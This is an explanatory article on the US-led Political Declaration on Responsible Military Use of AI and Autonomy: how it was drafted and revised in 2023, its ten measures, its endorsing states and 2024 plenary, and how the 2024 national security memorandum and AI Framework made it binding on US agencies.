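# The Biden White House and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

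## How the declaration was launched and rewritten in 2023

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page statement of ten measures that governments should take when their armed forces develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden's administration launched it in February 2023 and published a rewritten version that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, and none of its measures bans a weapon.

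The declaration's term "military AI capabilities" covers much more than weapons that pick and attack targets on their own, the subject of most public argument about military AI. In a commentary with the same title as the declaration, Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks (2023) include software that advises commanders, combines intelligence data, runs payroll or screens soldiers for promotion. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, while Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not. The declaration also defines both AI and autonomy broadly. It defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention once activated.

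### Who did what in Washington

The State and Defense Departments did the documented work on the declaration. Bonnie Jenkins had been the State Department's under secretary for arms control and international security since July 2021 and oversaw three bureaus, according to her official biography, *Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins*. One of them, the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, issued the U.S. State Department's February 2023 version of the declaration. Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart ran that bureau, later renamed Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability. She told reporters in a U.S. State Department briefing, *Nuclear Risk Reduction in the Hemisphere* (2024), that her staff had worked "very closely" with Defense Department colleagues to bring in more governments.

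The office of the under secretary of defense for policy handled the Pentagon's side of the work. Steene worked there, and Sasha Baker headed it in November 2023. Michael Horowitz, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, also spoke publicly in support of the declaration. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that he said it demonstrated a "throughline" in the American commitment to responsible behavior. Steene and Jenks credit the text and its endorsements to civilians and officers in both departments, and to allies and partners.

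The role of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign, defense and intelligence policy across departments, is less clear. Tarun Chhabra led its technology directorate, and Schneider's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* gives his title as deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. Little evidence ties the directorate to the drafting in 2023. The White House fact sheet that promoted the declaration, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), does not mention the NSC, and neither do Steene and Jenks. Chhabra did speak for the NSC on a closely related point in 2024, when he said that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" (quoted in GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*). By then the declaration no longer mentioned nuclear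 weapons. The directorate may well have done more, since coordination between departments rarely leaves a public record, but published accounts credit State and Defense.

### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-organizer. The summit produced its own "call to action". Reuters, in *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, described it as modest and counted more than 60 signatory countries. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law, puts the number at 57. China signed. Russia did not, because the organizers had not invited it, and neither did Brazil, India, Israel or South Africa.

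The signatories of the call promised to use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and to keep talking. They invited states to write national frameworks, strategies and principles, but did not write the principles themselves. The American text was more specific, with twelve statements of practice on matters such as testing, audits, training and the ability to switch a system off. Jenkins launched it at the end of the second day, to the surprise of some delegates, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023). *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts a general call with a more detailed American list, although the wording it quotes to illustrate this comes from the November revision.

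Jenkins told the summit that the United States approached military AI with "responsible speed". The phrase fits the document fairly well, since its drafters wanted armed forces to adopt AI, but carefully. They expected existing international law to supply the limits.

Jenkins also said that the declaration could be "a focal point for international cooperation", as TribLive reported. But no other government had publicly endorsed it by the end of October 2023. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) calls the lack of endorsers the main failing of the first version. American officials had meanwhile been asking other governments what they could accept. Stewart later said that her department had heard from many countries about their "comfort level" with the idea and what they wanted in the text.

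### From twelve statements to ten measures

On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris, visiting Britain to give a speech on AI and attend the government's AI Safety Summit, announced that 31 nations had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, date the rewritten text to 9 November. On 13 November the State Department held a launch event for putting the declaration into practice, and its rollout statement that day (U.S. State Department, 2023) listed 45 partner governments. These included the Netherlands and South Korea, the organizers of the Hague summit, which had been missing from Harris's list.

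The table below gives the ten measures in plain words and compares each with its February counterpart. Inside Unmanned Systems printed the February text in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

| Measure | What states should do (November 2023) | Change from February |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ensure that their military organizations adopt these principles and put them into practice | States no longer have to "publish" principles |
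| B | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within their obligations under international law; consider how AI could better protect civilians | "Effective" steps became "appropriate" ones; the sentence on civilians is new |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons | February covered "all" such capabilities; "effectively and appropriately" is new |
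| D | Take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias | "Deliberate" became "proactive" |
| E | Ensure that relevant personnel take appropriate care when they develop, deploy and use AI | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" disappeared |
| F | Let relevant defense personnel see and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system | February required auditability alone and named no auditor |
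| G | Train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to know its limits and to resist automation bias | The mention of automation bias is new |
| H | Give each capability explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them | None |
| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness across a system's whole life; check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features | Minor rewording |
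| J | Put safeguards against failure in place, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences or deactivate a misbehaving system | In February these abilities were design requirements; now they are examples |

Automation bias, in measure G, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without judging it for oneself. A case that Stewart described to Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, shows why measure H matters. In that case, a military designs a system for one purpose and then, in the middle of an operation, moves it to a different setting without changing it.

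Ten of the twelve February statements survived one for one in the November version, in a new order. An eleventh, on continued discussion among states, moved to the commitments at the end of the document. Endorsing states still undertake to "pursue continued discussions" and to bring the measures to the rest of the world, contrary to Depp's claim that the new version "completely abandoned" this promise. However, the November version dropped a line saying that these talks would cover how states would apply the practices to their exports of military AI.

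Depp considers the other changes, except the one on nuclear weapons, to be either improvements or trivial. That seems right for measures F and G but too generous for several of the rest. Removing "all" from measure C leaves more room for exceptions. The ability to deactivate a system is now one example of an appropriate safeguard, which is a weaker demand than requiring engineers to build it in. Measure E lost "human judgment", its most relevant phrase for autonomous weapons. The new preamble is firmer on law, however. The February version tied AI in armed conflict to international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, and the November version adds that every military use of AI must comply with applicable international law.

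### The nuclear clause

The twelfth statement in the February version has no counterpart in the November version. It said that states should keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy. Su and colleagues trace the language to a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Depp finds similar wording in the US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year. Cutting the clause therefore left US policy unchanged, but Washington gave up the chance to bind other states, at least politically, to the same rule.

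Su and colleagues attribute the removal of the sentence on nuclear use to consultations with allies, which had shown that the subject needed "much more discussion", according to Jenkins's remarks at the launch event of 13 November. Depp writes that many of the governments that signed were reluctant to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Presumably, a government that rejects nuclear weapons altogether would not want to endorse a sentence about the proper way to decide on their use, because it implies that somebody may properly make that decision. Depp identifies no particular government, and Jenkins's phrase gives no motive, so this explanation rests on Depp's account. It is reasonably consistent with the list of endorsers, which includes Austria and Ireland as well as nuclear-armed France and Britain.

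Depp understood the trade but regretted it, because handing parts of nuclear command to machines is among the most consequential things a state could do with AI. He urged Washington to take the clause to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council instead. American officials later pursued the pledge in other settings, including with China in 2024.

### Closing commitments and limiting words

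After the ten measures come six commitments, and the verb changes. States "should" take the measures; endorsing states "will" do what follows:

- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out;
- support other efforts toward responsible and lawful use;
- continue discussions among themselves;
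- promote the measures, refine them and add new ones where they see fit;
- engage other countries, including in other forums, without prejudice to talks already under way there.

The second item is the nearest thing in the document to a reporting duty, and each government decides for itself what information is appropriate.

Steene and Jenks explain many of the other qualifiers. They write "to promote the Declaration", and no endorsing state has to accept their reading, but Steene helped draft the declaration, so their reading is the best available guide to what the American side meant. They note that measure C covers development and deployment "but not use". A senior official should therefore review a high-consequence system before forces field it. Measures B, E and G, on law, care and training, cover how forces then use it. Measure F, they say, gives no one outside a state's own defense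 establishment any right to inspect its systems, so an ally, parliament or court could not invoke it.

In measure D, the drafters wrote "minimize" rather than "eliminate" because no one can remove all unintended bias from a system. They specified "unintended" because a military may want some bias. For example, software that screens officers for promotion might deliberately favor air defense specialists or people with language skills. In measures I and J, "appropriate" means stricter tests and stronger safeguards where a failure would do more harm. Steene and Jenks give the self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle as an example of a safeguard under J, since it can react much faster than a person watching a screen. Most of these qualifiers have a sensible purpose, but they also leave each government to make nearly every judgment about its own compliance.

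### Pentagon and NATO origins

Much of the declaration's content predates it. The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), and NATO adopted a very similar set in 2021. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the February text as an internationalized version of both sets. Traceability corresponds to measure F, reliability to measures H and I, and governability to measure J.

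Measure D shows the borrowing most clearly. The Pentagon's equity principle is a commitment to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and the February text also used "deliberate". The November text changed this to "proactive steps", the phrase in NATO's principle. Depp takes the new adjective to mean that states should fix bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that the drafters replaced American wording with wording that NATO's members had already approved.

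Steene and Jenks cite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, as the model for measure C. The department first issued it in 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit. With specified exceptions, it requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces field it. The phrase "appropriate care" in measure E also has a forerunner in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. When the new text came out, Baker told Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, that the declaration "builds on" more than a decade of Pentagon work. Endorsement required little of the United States that its own rules did not already contain, so any change in behavior would have to come from governments without such rules.

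### The objection that it binds no one

The declaration drew criticism on the first day. Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the Arms Control Association, a nongovernmental group in Washington, said in the group's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that the principles were commendable but "not readily enforceable". He said any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to follow them and "violate them with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos saw the declaration as a response to pressure for a binding ban on weapons that can kill without human control. Many states had sought a ban in talks among governmental experts, held since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty, while the United States and other advanced military powers resisted. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots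 called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work toward a treaty.

The drafters acknowledge that the declaration is not legally binding. Steene and Jenks call it "an important first step, but still only a first step", to be followed by meetings at which endorsing states would compare their practices. Stewart gave a fuller defense in her interview with Kimball and Giacomo. She argued that governments have no agreed definition of AI and that the technology changes so fast that a treaty written now might soon be outdated. Asked whether she saw a place for a binding agreement, she answered "Eventually, yes".

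Part of that defense is sound, because after years of meetings the expert group had not even agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The charge of sabotage also seems exaggerated, since Austria, which the Arms Control Association lists among the governments seeking a binding ban, had endorsed the declaration by 13 November. But Stewart described the American position as shared understanding first and law later, whereas in the expert group the United States had opposed a binding instrument outright.

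Klare's point about enforcement went unanswered, and the same interview shows why it matters. Kimball and Giacomo asked Stewart about reports that Israel, which had not endorsed the declaration, was using an AI system called Lavender to choose targets in Gaza with little human review. They asked whether this was the automation bias that measure G is meant to prevent. Stewart said she hoped countries would take steps to prevent automation bias, but she could not comment on the reports.

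## The endorsing states, the 2024 plenary and the working groups

The declaration had 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, when Harris announced the first group, and 58 at the end of 2024. Published figures from the months between often differ by one or two, usually because some leave out the United States. Harris's figure of 31 and the U.S. State Department's 13 November figure of 45 partner governments both exclude it, so the full totals were 32 and 46. Vergun's figure of 47 later that month probably reflects a new endorsement after the State Department's statement.

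Horowitz put the number of endorsing states at 51 in January 2024, "including the United States", according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024). A State Department official gave 53 in Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’*, published just before the endorsing states first met in March. One more government joined during that meeting, bringing the total to 54, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). The "53 other nations" in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) are those 54 minus the United States.

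After that, growth slowed. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a count of 58 endorsing states at the end of December 2024. The United States' submission to the United Nations, *Resolution 79/239 “Artificial Intelligence in the military domain”*, gives the same number for March 2025. There is no sign of a later official list, or of any state joining or withdrawing since. A government that lost interest would have little reason to withdraw formally, because endorsement creates no legal duty.

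### Who endorsed and who stayed out

Of the 45 partner governments on the list of 13 November 2023, 36 were European, on a broad definition that includes Armenia, Cyprus, Georgia and Türkiye. The other nine were Australia, Canada, Japan, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea. The list included no Latin American governments. Norway and Poland were the only NATO members missing.

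Later endorsers made the group more varied. Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine had joined by the March meeting, and Depp also names the Dominican Republic. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) used archived web pages to identify Panama, Ethiopia and Israel among the newer endorsers by late October. The State Department official quoted before the meeting said the list was not "a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list". That is true of the newcomers, but most of the "usual suspects" had also endorsed, and more than half of the endorsers in March 2024 were still European.

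Depp thought some states' absence mattered more than others'. Norway had still not endorsed the declaration when he wrote in March 2024, and neither had the Philippines, where the United States might want to base autonomous systems. He worried that allies who consider such systems unsafe may object to integrating their forces with them.

Many of the endorsing states are small, but the list also includes four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and, since 2024, Israel) and two governments that were using AI in major wars when they joined, Ukraine and Israel. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea stayed out, as did most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. The governments that American planners worry about most have therefore not made even a political commitment under the declaration.

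None of these governments appears to have publicly explained why it did not endorse the declaration, so commentators have guessed. In November 2023, DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that China and Russia objected more to who wrote the declaration than to what it said. It also suggested that Israel and Ukraine held back because they were using AI in their own wars. That second explanation now looks doubtful, because both countries endorsed the declaration within a year, while still fighting.

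China's record only partly supports the guess that it stayed out of the Declaration because the United States led it. Beijing signed the call to action at The Hague in 2023 and, that November, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, a British-led document that Washington also signed. But in September 2024 it declined to join the "Blueprint for Action" at the second REAIM summit in Seoul, which was not an American initiative. India and Israel declined too. Israel endorsed the American text that same year, so it was evidently willing to accept some political commitments on military AI, but not those in the Blueprint.

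Russia has at least explained its opposition to a related text, a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored and Russia voted against in November 2024. Palayer and Bruun summarize Russia's complaints that the resolution would fragment existing talks, used unclear terms, relied on criteria from outside international law and reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Most of these complaints would apply at least as well to a declaration that one government drafted and took to its partners. The worry about fragmentation also appears in the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the following year's yearbook chapter. The State Department official denied any attempt to bypass the UN and argued that disagreements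 there should not stop progress elsewhere.

### The plenary at College Park

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland in College Park. The State Department organized it with the Defense Department, and the university's Center for International and Security Studies co-hosted. The 161 participants, some of them online, came from 60 countries. These were 46 of the 54 endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 observers that had not endorsed the declaration.

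The meeting was closed to the public. Its agenda covered every military use of AI, from unmanned weapons and battle networks to chatbots, cybersecurity, maintenance and personnel management. The organizers wanted military officers and officials from science and technology agencies to attend, as well as diplomats. Stewart gave the keynote on the first day, and Madeline Mortelmans, the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, gave the keynote on the second. Mortelmans told Breaking Defense that the two departments did not want the declaration to be "just a piece of paper".

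Much of the program came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson of its Chief Digital and AI Office took delegates through the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide the office had released in November 2023 to help officials apply the department's AI principles. Johnson said afterwards that allied delegations had welcomed the decision to share such material openly. The declaration contains no metrics for showing that a state follows its principles, and Johnson described the problem the plenary had left unsolved as how to get from broad principles to tests and metrics "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

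Several governments, including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, also described how they were developing their own policies to carry out the measures. Mortelmans singled out Ukraine's use of AI and autonomy in combat as experience others could learn from.

Unintended bias came up repeatedly. According to the University of Maryland account, participants discussed how some bias in data is unavoidable, and how in war it can do more than discriminate by race, sex or religion. A biased system may mistake a civilian for a combatant, "with deadly consequences". Representative Ted Lieu, co-chair of a bipartisan congressional task force on AI, told the center's director, Nancy Gallagher, that the most advanced models are a black box even to the people who build them, and that poor or incomplete data can corrupt the results further. This opacity complicates measure F, on audits, because an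 auditor could examine all of a system's data and documentation and still not know why a model had produced a particular output.

### The three working groups

The endorsing states set up three working groups to continue the work between plenaries and chose five governments to lead them for a year. Palayer and Bruun describe the groups' job as holding technical exchanges, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. Each group took on three of the declaration's ten measures.

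| Group | Leads | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I and J: well-defined uses, testing, and safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F and G: appropriate care, auditable systems, and training |
| Oversight | Austria | B, C and D: legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and unintended bias |

Measure A, the general duty to adopt the principles, went to no group and stayed with each government.

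The United States took the most technical subjects because, Mortelmans said, it had "particular comparative advantage" there. Stewart warned against treating even these as simple. Defining what a system is for "sounds very basic", she said, but people get it wrong all the time. She mentioned lawyers whom courts had fined for filing briefs written with ChatGPT that cited invented cases. A similar mistake by an armed force could be catastrophic.

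Austria was a more surprising choice to lead work on legal review and senior oversight under a voluntary declaration, because it was one of the governments most active in the campaign for binding rules. A few weeks after the plenary, it hosted a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, with more than 1,000 participants from 144 countries, and later that year it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Austria led the work alone because no other government had come forward as co-lead by the end of the plenary.

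### After March 2024

The State Department official described plans for an annual plenary, hosted each year by a different endorsing state, with smaller meetings in between for exchanges, workshops and wargames. The smaller meetings would report to the plenary, which would record the lessons and set the next year's agenda. The second plenary was due in 2025, at a location not yet decided.

Much less of this is public. On 29 October 2024, supporters of the declaration held a side event at the UN called "Delivering Concrete Solutions". UN Web TV has a recording of about 72 minutes which, according to its description, covers how endorsing states were "putting principles into action". On the same day, the Pentagon's AI office opened an invitation-only forum on responsible AI in Reston, Virginia, with allied officials present. Paul Robards of the Australian Defence Department told DefenseScoop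 there that endorsement was part of Australia's "commitment to building trust with our partners and allies". That is a good reason to sign, but it concerns Australia's alliances rather than how its forces use AI.

None of the three working groups appears to have published a report, a standard or a guide, and there is little public evidence of the planned workshops and wargames. Some practical work did take place. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* mentions "capacity-building work previously done" under the declaration but does not describe it.

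There is no public record of a second plenary, in 2025 or since. Bruun and colleagues review diplomacy on military AI in 2025 in some detail, including the postponement of the third REAIM summit from September 2025 to February 2026, but mention the declaration only as one of several initiatives listed in the secretary-general's report. Horowitz, who had promoted the declaration from inside the Pentagon, used the past tense about it in February 2026, which is also some evidence against a second plenary. The 2024 plenary was closed, yet officials were giving interviews about it within days, so a second closed meeting would probably have become known too, though it could have gone unnoticed. Most likely it never happened, given the change of US administration in January 2025.

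Israel wrote in its 2025 submission to the UN that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration and looked forward to joining future meetings.

### What endorsers have shown of their practice

Endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but none appears to have published a measure-by-measure account. The nearest substitutes are the papers that 31 UN member states, not all of them endorsers, sent to the secretary-general for his 2025 report. The states submitted these at the General Assembly's request, not as reports under the declaration.

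The American paper is the more detailed of the two that show the problem. It describes the Pentagon's first AI strategy, from 2018, its program for complying with the law of war and its policy on autonomous weapons, and calls the whole body of policy "the gold standard". But the strategy and the weapons policy both predate the declaration, so they are not evidence that endorsing it changed anything.

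Israel's paper repeats the measures on legal reviews, senior oversight and appropriate care almost word for word, and presents them as principles that many states share. It describes no Israeli procedure for any of them. It also leaves out testing, audits, bias and the training meant to counter automation bias. Israel offered the list as a selection, so leaving these out does not amount to rejecting them. But Stewart's interviewers had asked about automation bias in connection with Lavender, and Israel's endorsement has not led to a public answer.

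The declaration has no inspectors, no common format for reports and no body to receive them, so an outsider cannot tell a government that has rewritten its testing rules from one that has only endorsed the declaration. Stewart defended the closed format by saying it let governments talk to one another about "the challenges that they're experiencing". He has a point, because few armed forces would describe a failed test in front of campaigners or rivals, and an official who hears about the failure in private may avoid repeating it.

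The argument is most persuasive for states that have little military AI so far. The State Department official hoped that they could "get ahead of the issue" before they bought any. The official also said that simply deciding whom to send to College Park had already forced governments to work out which of their agencies should handle the subject, a modest organizational change that required no inspectors. Horowitz and Kahn add that such help is valuable because states are already fielding AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any".

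Depp's objection is harder to answer. He wrote that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior" and amounts to writing down a norm that exists anyway. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, partly answered this at the Reston forum by saying that allies and partners were using the Pentagon's guidelines and toolkits, though she named none of them in the remarks that DefenseScoop reported. A better answer would be an example of a government that wrote its first procedure for legal review or testing after endorsing the declaration, but no endorsing state has published one.

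## The October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security

The United States itself came closest to providing such an example, although it already had procedures of its own. On 24 October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a presidential instruction to federal agencies on AI and national security. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), or AI Framework, stated that their military use of AI "shall adhere" to the declaration's principles and measures. This made the voluntary international declaration binding on American agencies, at least until President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

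### How the NSC produced the memorandum

Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required White House national security officials to write a memorandum on adopting AI for security purposes and on its possible use by adversaries (Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). The National Security Council (NSC) prepared it (Liang, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, 2024). A group of government lawyers worked with the policy staff on existing law and new legal questions. When Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University, he thanked colleagues from the NSC, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

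There is therefore much better evidence of the NSC's role here than in the drafting of the declaration, though the evidence for the technology directorate in particular is weaker. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Chhabra discussed the coming memorandum in public that June, together with Maher Bitar, the NSC's coordinator for intelligence and defense policy. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI and a former NSC director for technology, discussed it as one of its authors in *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The directorate probably did much of the drafting, but no published account describes how these offices divided the work.

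The memorandum aimed to keep the American lead in AI, use AI for national security, and build international agreement on how to govern it. Most of the text covers matters the declaration does not address, such as computer chips, electricity, visas for AI specialists and espionage against AI companies. The opening section warns that the United States could lose ground to rivals unless it adopts AI with "responsible speed", a phrase Jenkins had used in The Hague.

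CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that the memorandum concentrates on frontier AI, the general-purpose models near the limit of current performance, whereas the AI Framework covers all kinds of AI. The Framework therefore matters more for the declaration, since armed forces also use a lot of older and narrower software.

### Where the declaration enters

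The two documents name the declaration three times. Two of the references are in section 5 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which deals with international governance. The section gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international AI norms, in coordination with the Pentagon and several other agencies. Those norms had to be "as consistent as possible" with American domestic rules and international frameworks that the United States supported. The declaration appears in parentheses as an example of such a framework, after the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, a set of principles from the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, and a UN General Assembly resolution. The next paragraph went further and required the strategy to advance the declaration's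 measures, along with the memorandum's own norms and practices, in national security uses of AI.

The deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office, so delivery depended on his successor's State Department. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held before the memorandum was published, a senior official mentioned only "a nod" to the administration's diplomacy and a direction to do more of it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), published with the memorandum, listed the declaration, with 56 endorsing states, among the past year's diplomatic results.

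The third reference, in the AI Framework's statement of scope, matters most because it governs what American forces do rather than what American diplomats promote. It applies to all "AI use in military contexts", whether or not a system is dangerous. But it is a single sentence, with no procedure for agencies to show that they comply. A footnote adds that the Framework creates no rights enforceable in court, which left compliance to the agencies and the White House.

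Other passages resemble the declaration without naming it. Section 4.2 of the memorandum, the basis for the AI Framework, calls for military AI to operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control", a phrase that appears word for word in the declaration's preamble. The Framework's rule on estimating civilian casualties repeats most of measure I, including the requirement for testing within "well-defined uses" and throughout a system's life. The drafters almost certainly copied the declaration in these two places.

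The rest of the overlap is weaker evidence that the memorandum drew on the declaration. Both texts call for training against automation bias, for example. But the memorandum describes the AI Framework as a counterpart to the budget office's March 2024 rules for other federal uses of AI, and those rules are at least as likely a source for its routine provisions. In one place, the memorandum is closer to older Pentagon language than to the declaration. Its list of risks mentions "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that had disappeared from measure E.

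### What the AI Framework required

Section 4.2 made the NSC's Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials from the main departments, responsible for approving the AI Framework. The committee also had to review the Framework periodically and could amend it without a new presidential memorandum. CSIS gives this as one reason for publishing two documents. Sullivan said the government would update the rules regularly because some capabilities and legal problems had not emerged yet.

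The rules cover AI that forms part of a "national security system", broadly a government system for intelligence or military purposes. They prohibit nine uses, some outright and others unless an agency meets certain conditions. Most concern civil liberties. For instance, an agency may not track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, or infer a person's religion from biometric data alone. Others concern intelligence and war. An agency may not circulate an analysis based only on AI output without sufficiently warning readers, and may not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.

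"High-impact" AI is legal but needs safeguards. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, international norms, human rights, safety and several other interests. The AI Framework gives a non-exhaustive list of activities that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military action.

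From April 2025, an agency could use high-impact AI only if it followed minimum practices. It had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, check the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions, train the operators and keep monitoring the results. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system. A separate category covers AI that affects federal personnel, which would include the promotion software that Steene and Jenks used as an example of deliberate bias. The employing agency would have to offer, where practicable, a way to dispute the result.

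Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a governance board within 60 days, and send the national security adviser an inventory of its high-impact AI every year. The chief AI officer could waive one or more minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer could do this if a practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to the national security adviser within three days. Liang notes that no waiver was available for the prohibited uses.

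### The declaration and the Framework compared

The table pairs each measure with the closest American rule. The rules paired with measures D to J are minimum practices for high-impact AI, except the one paired with E, which is a general accountability rule.

| Measure | Nearest rule in the AI Framework |
|---|---|
| A: adopt the principles | Military use of AI must adhere to the declaration |
| B: legality and legal reviews | All use must comply with domestic and international law; no set procedure for legal review, and nothing on using AI to protect civilians better |
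| C: senior oversight | A chief AI officer and a governance board in every agency; senior approval for uses that pose significant risks |
| D: unintended bias | Find and reduce harmful bias, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups |
| E: appropriate care | Clear human accountability for decisions based on AI; ways to hold developers, operators and users responsible |
| F: auditable systems | Records of where data came from and how good it is; an evaluation by people outside the development team, where practicable |
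| G: training and automation bias | Train and assess operators on the particular system; processes to prevent overreliance |
| H: well-defined uses | State the intended purpose and show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives |
| I: testing across the life cycle | Realistic tests before use, then regular monitoring and human reviews |
| J: safeguards against failure | Record likely failures, reduce new risks and protect staff who report unsafe behavior; no explicit requirement for an off switch |

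The American rules are more specific than the declaration on almost every point, but most of them cover fewer systems. The declaration's measures apply to every military AI capability, while the AI Framework only encourages agencies to extend the minimum practices to AI that is not high-impact. For an ordinary maintenance or logistics tool, adhering to the declaration may have been the main new obligation.

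The Framework also contains much that the declaration lacks, most importantly prohibitions and protections for civil liberties. In December 2024 Buchanan described the declaration as the administration's view of how armed forces and intelligence agencies "should and shouldn't" use AI. He was right about "should" but not about "shouldn't", because the declaration names no forbidden use.

Waivers are another addition. A chief AI officer could waive only the minimum practices, which do not include the duty to adhere to the declaration. On a literal reading, an agency that had waived a testing requirement would still owe "appropriate and rigorous" testing under measure I. There seems to be no public case in which anyone relied on this reading, and an agency in a hurry could probably have interpreted "appropriate" loosely enough to comply.

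AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems stayed under Directive 3000.09, so for these the Deputies Committee relied mainly on the Pentagon's existing rules.

### A hypothetical system that recommends targets

To see how the two sets of rules would work in practice, suppose an army acquires software that scans drone video, marks vehicles it identifies as enemy rocket launchers, and recommends them as targets. A commander then decides whether to strike.

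Under measure C, senior officials would oversee the development and deployment of this software, because a wrong recommendation could kill civilians. They would not have to approve each strike, so under measure G the commander and staff would need to learn, for example, that the software mistakes timber trucks for launchers in poor light, and to practice rejecting its advice. Under measure I, the army would test the software on the kinds of terrain and vehicles it will encounter. If the software keeps learning from new video, the army should also check that critical safety features, such as an alert for nearby hospitals, still work. Under measure J, the unit should be able to notice when recommendations go wrong and switch the software off.

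If the army were American, its lawyers would turn to the AI Framework's prohibitions. If the software also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, the prohibitions would allow the army to use that function only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it and responsible for the estimates. No waiver could remove those conditions.

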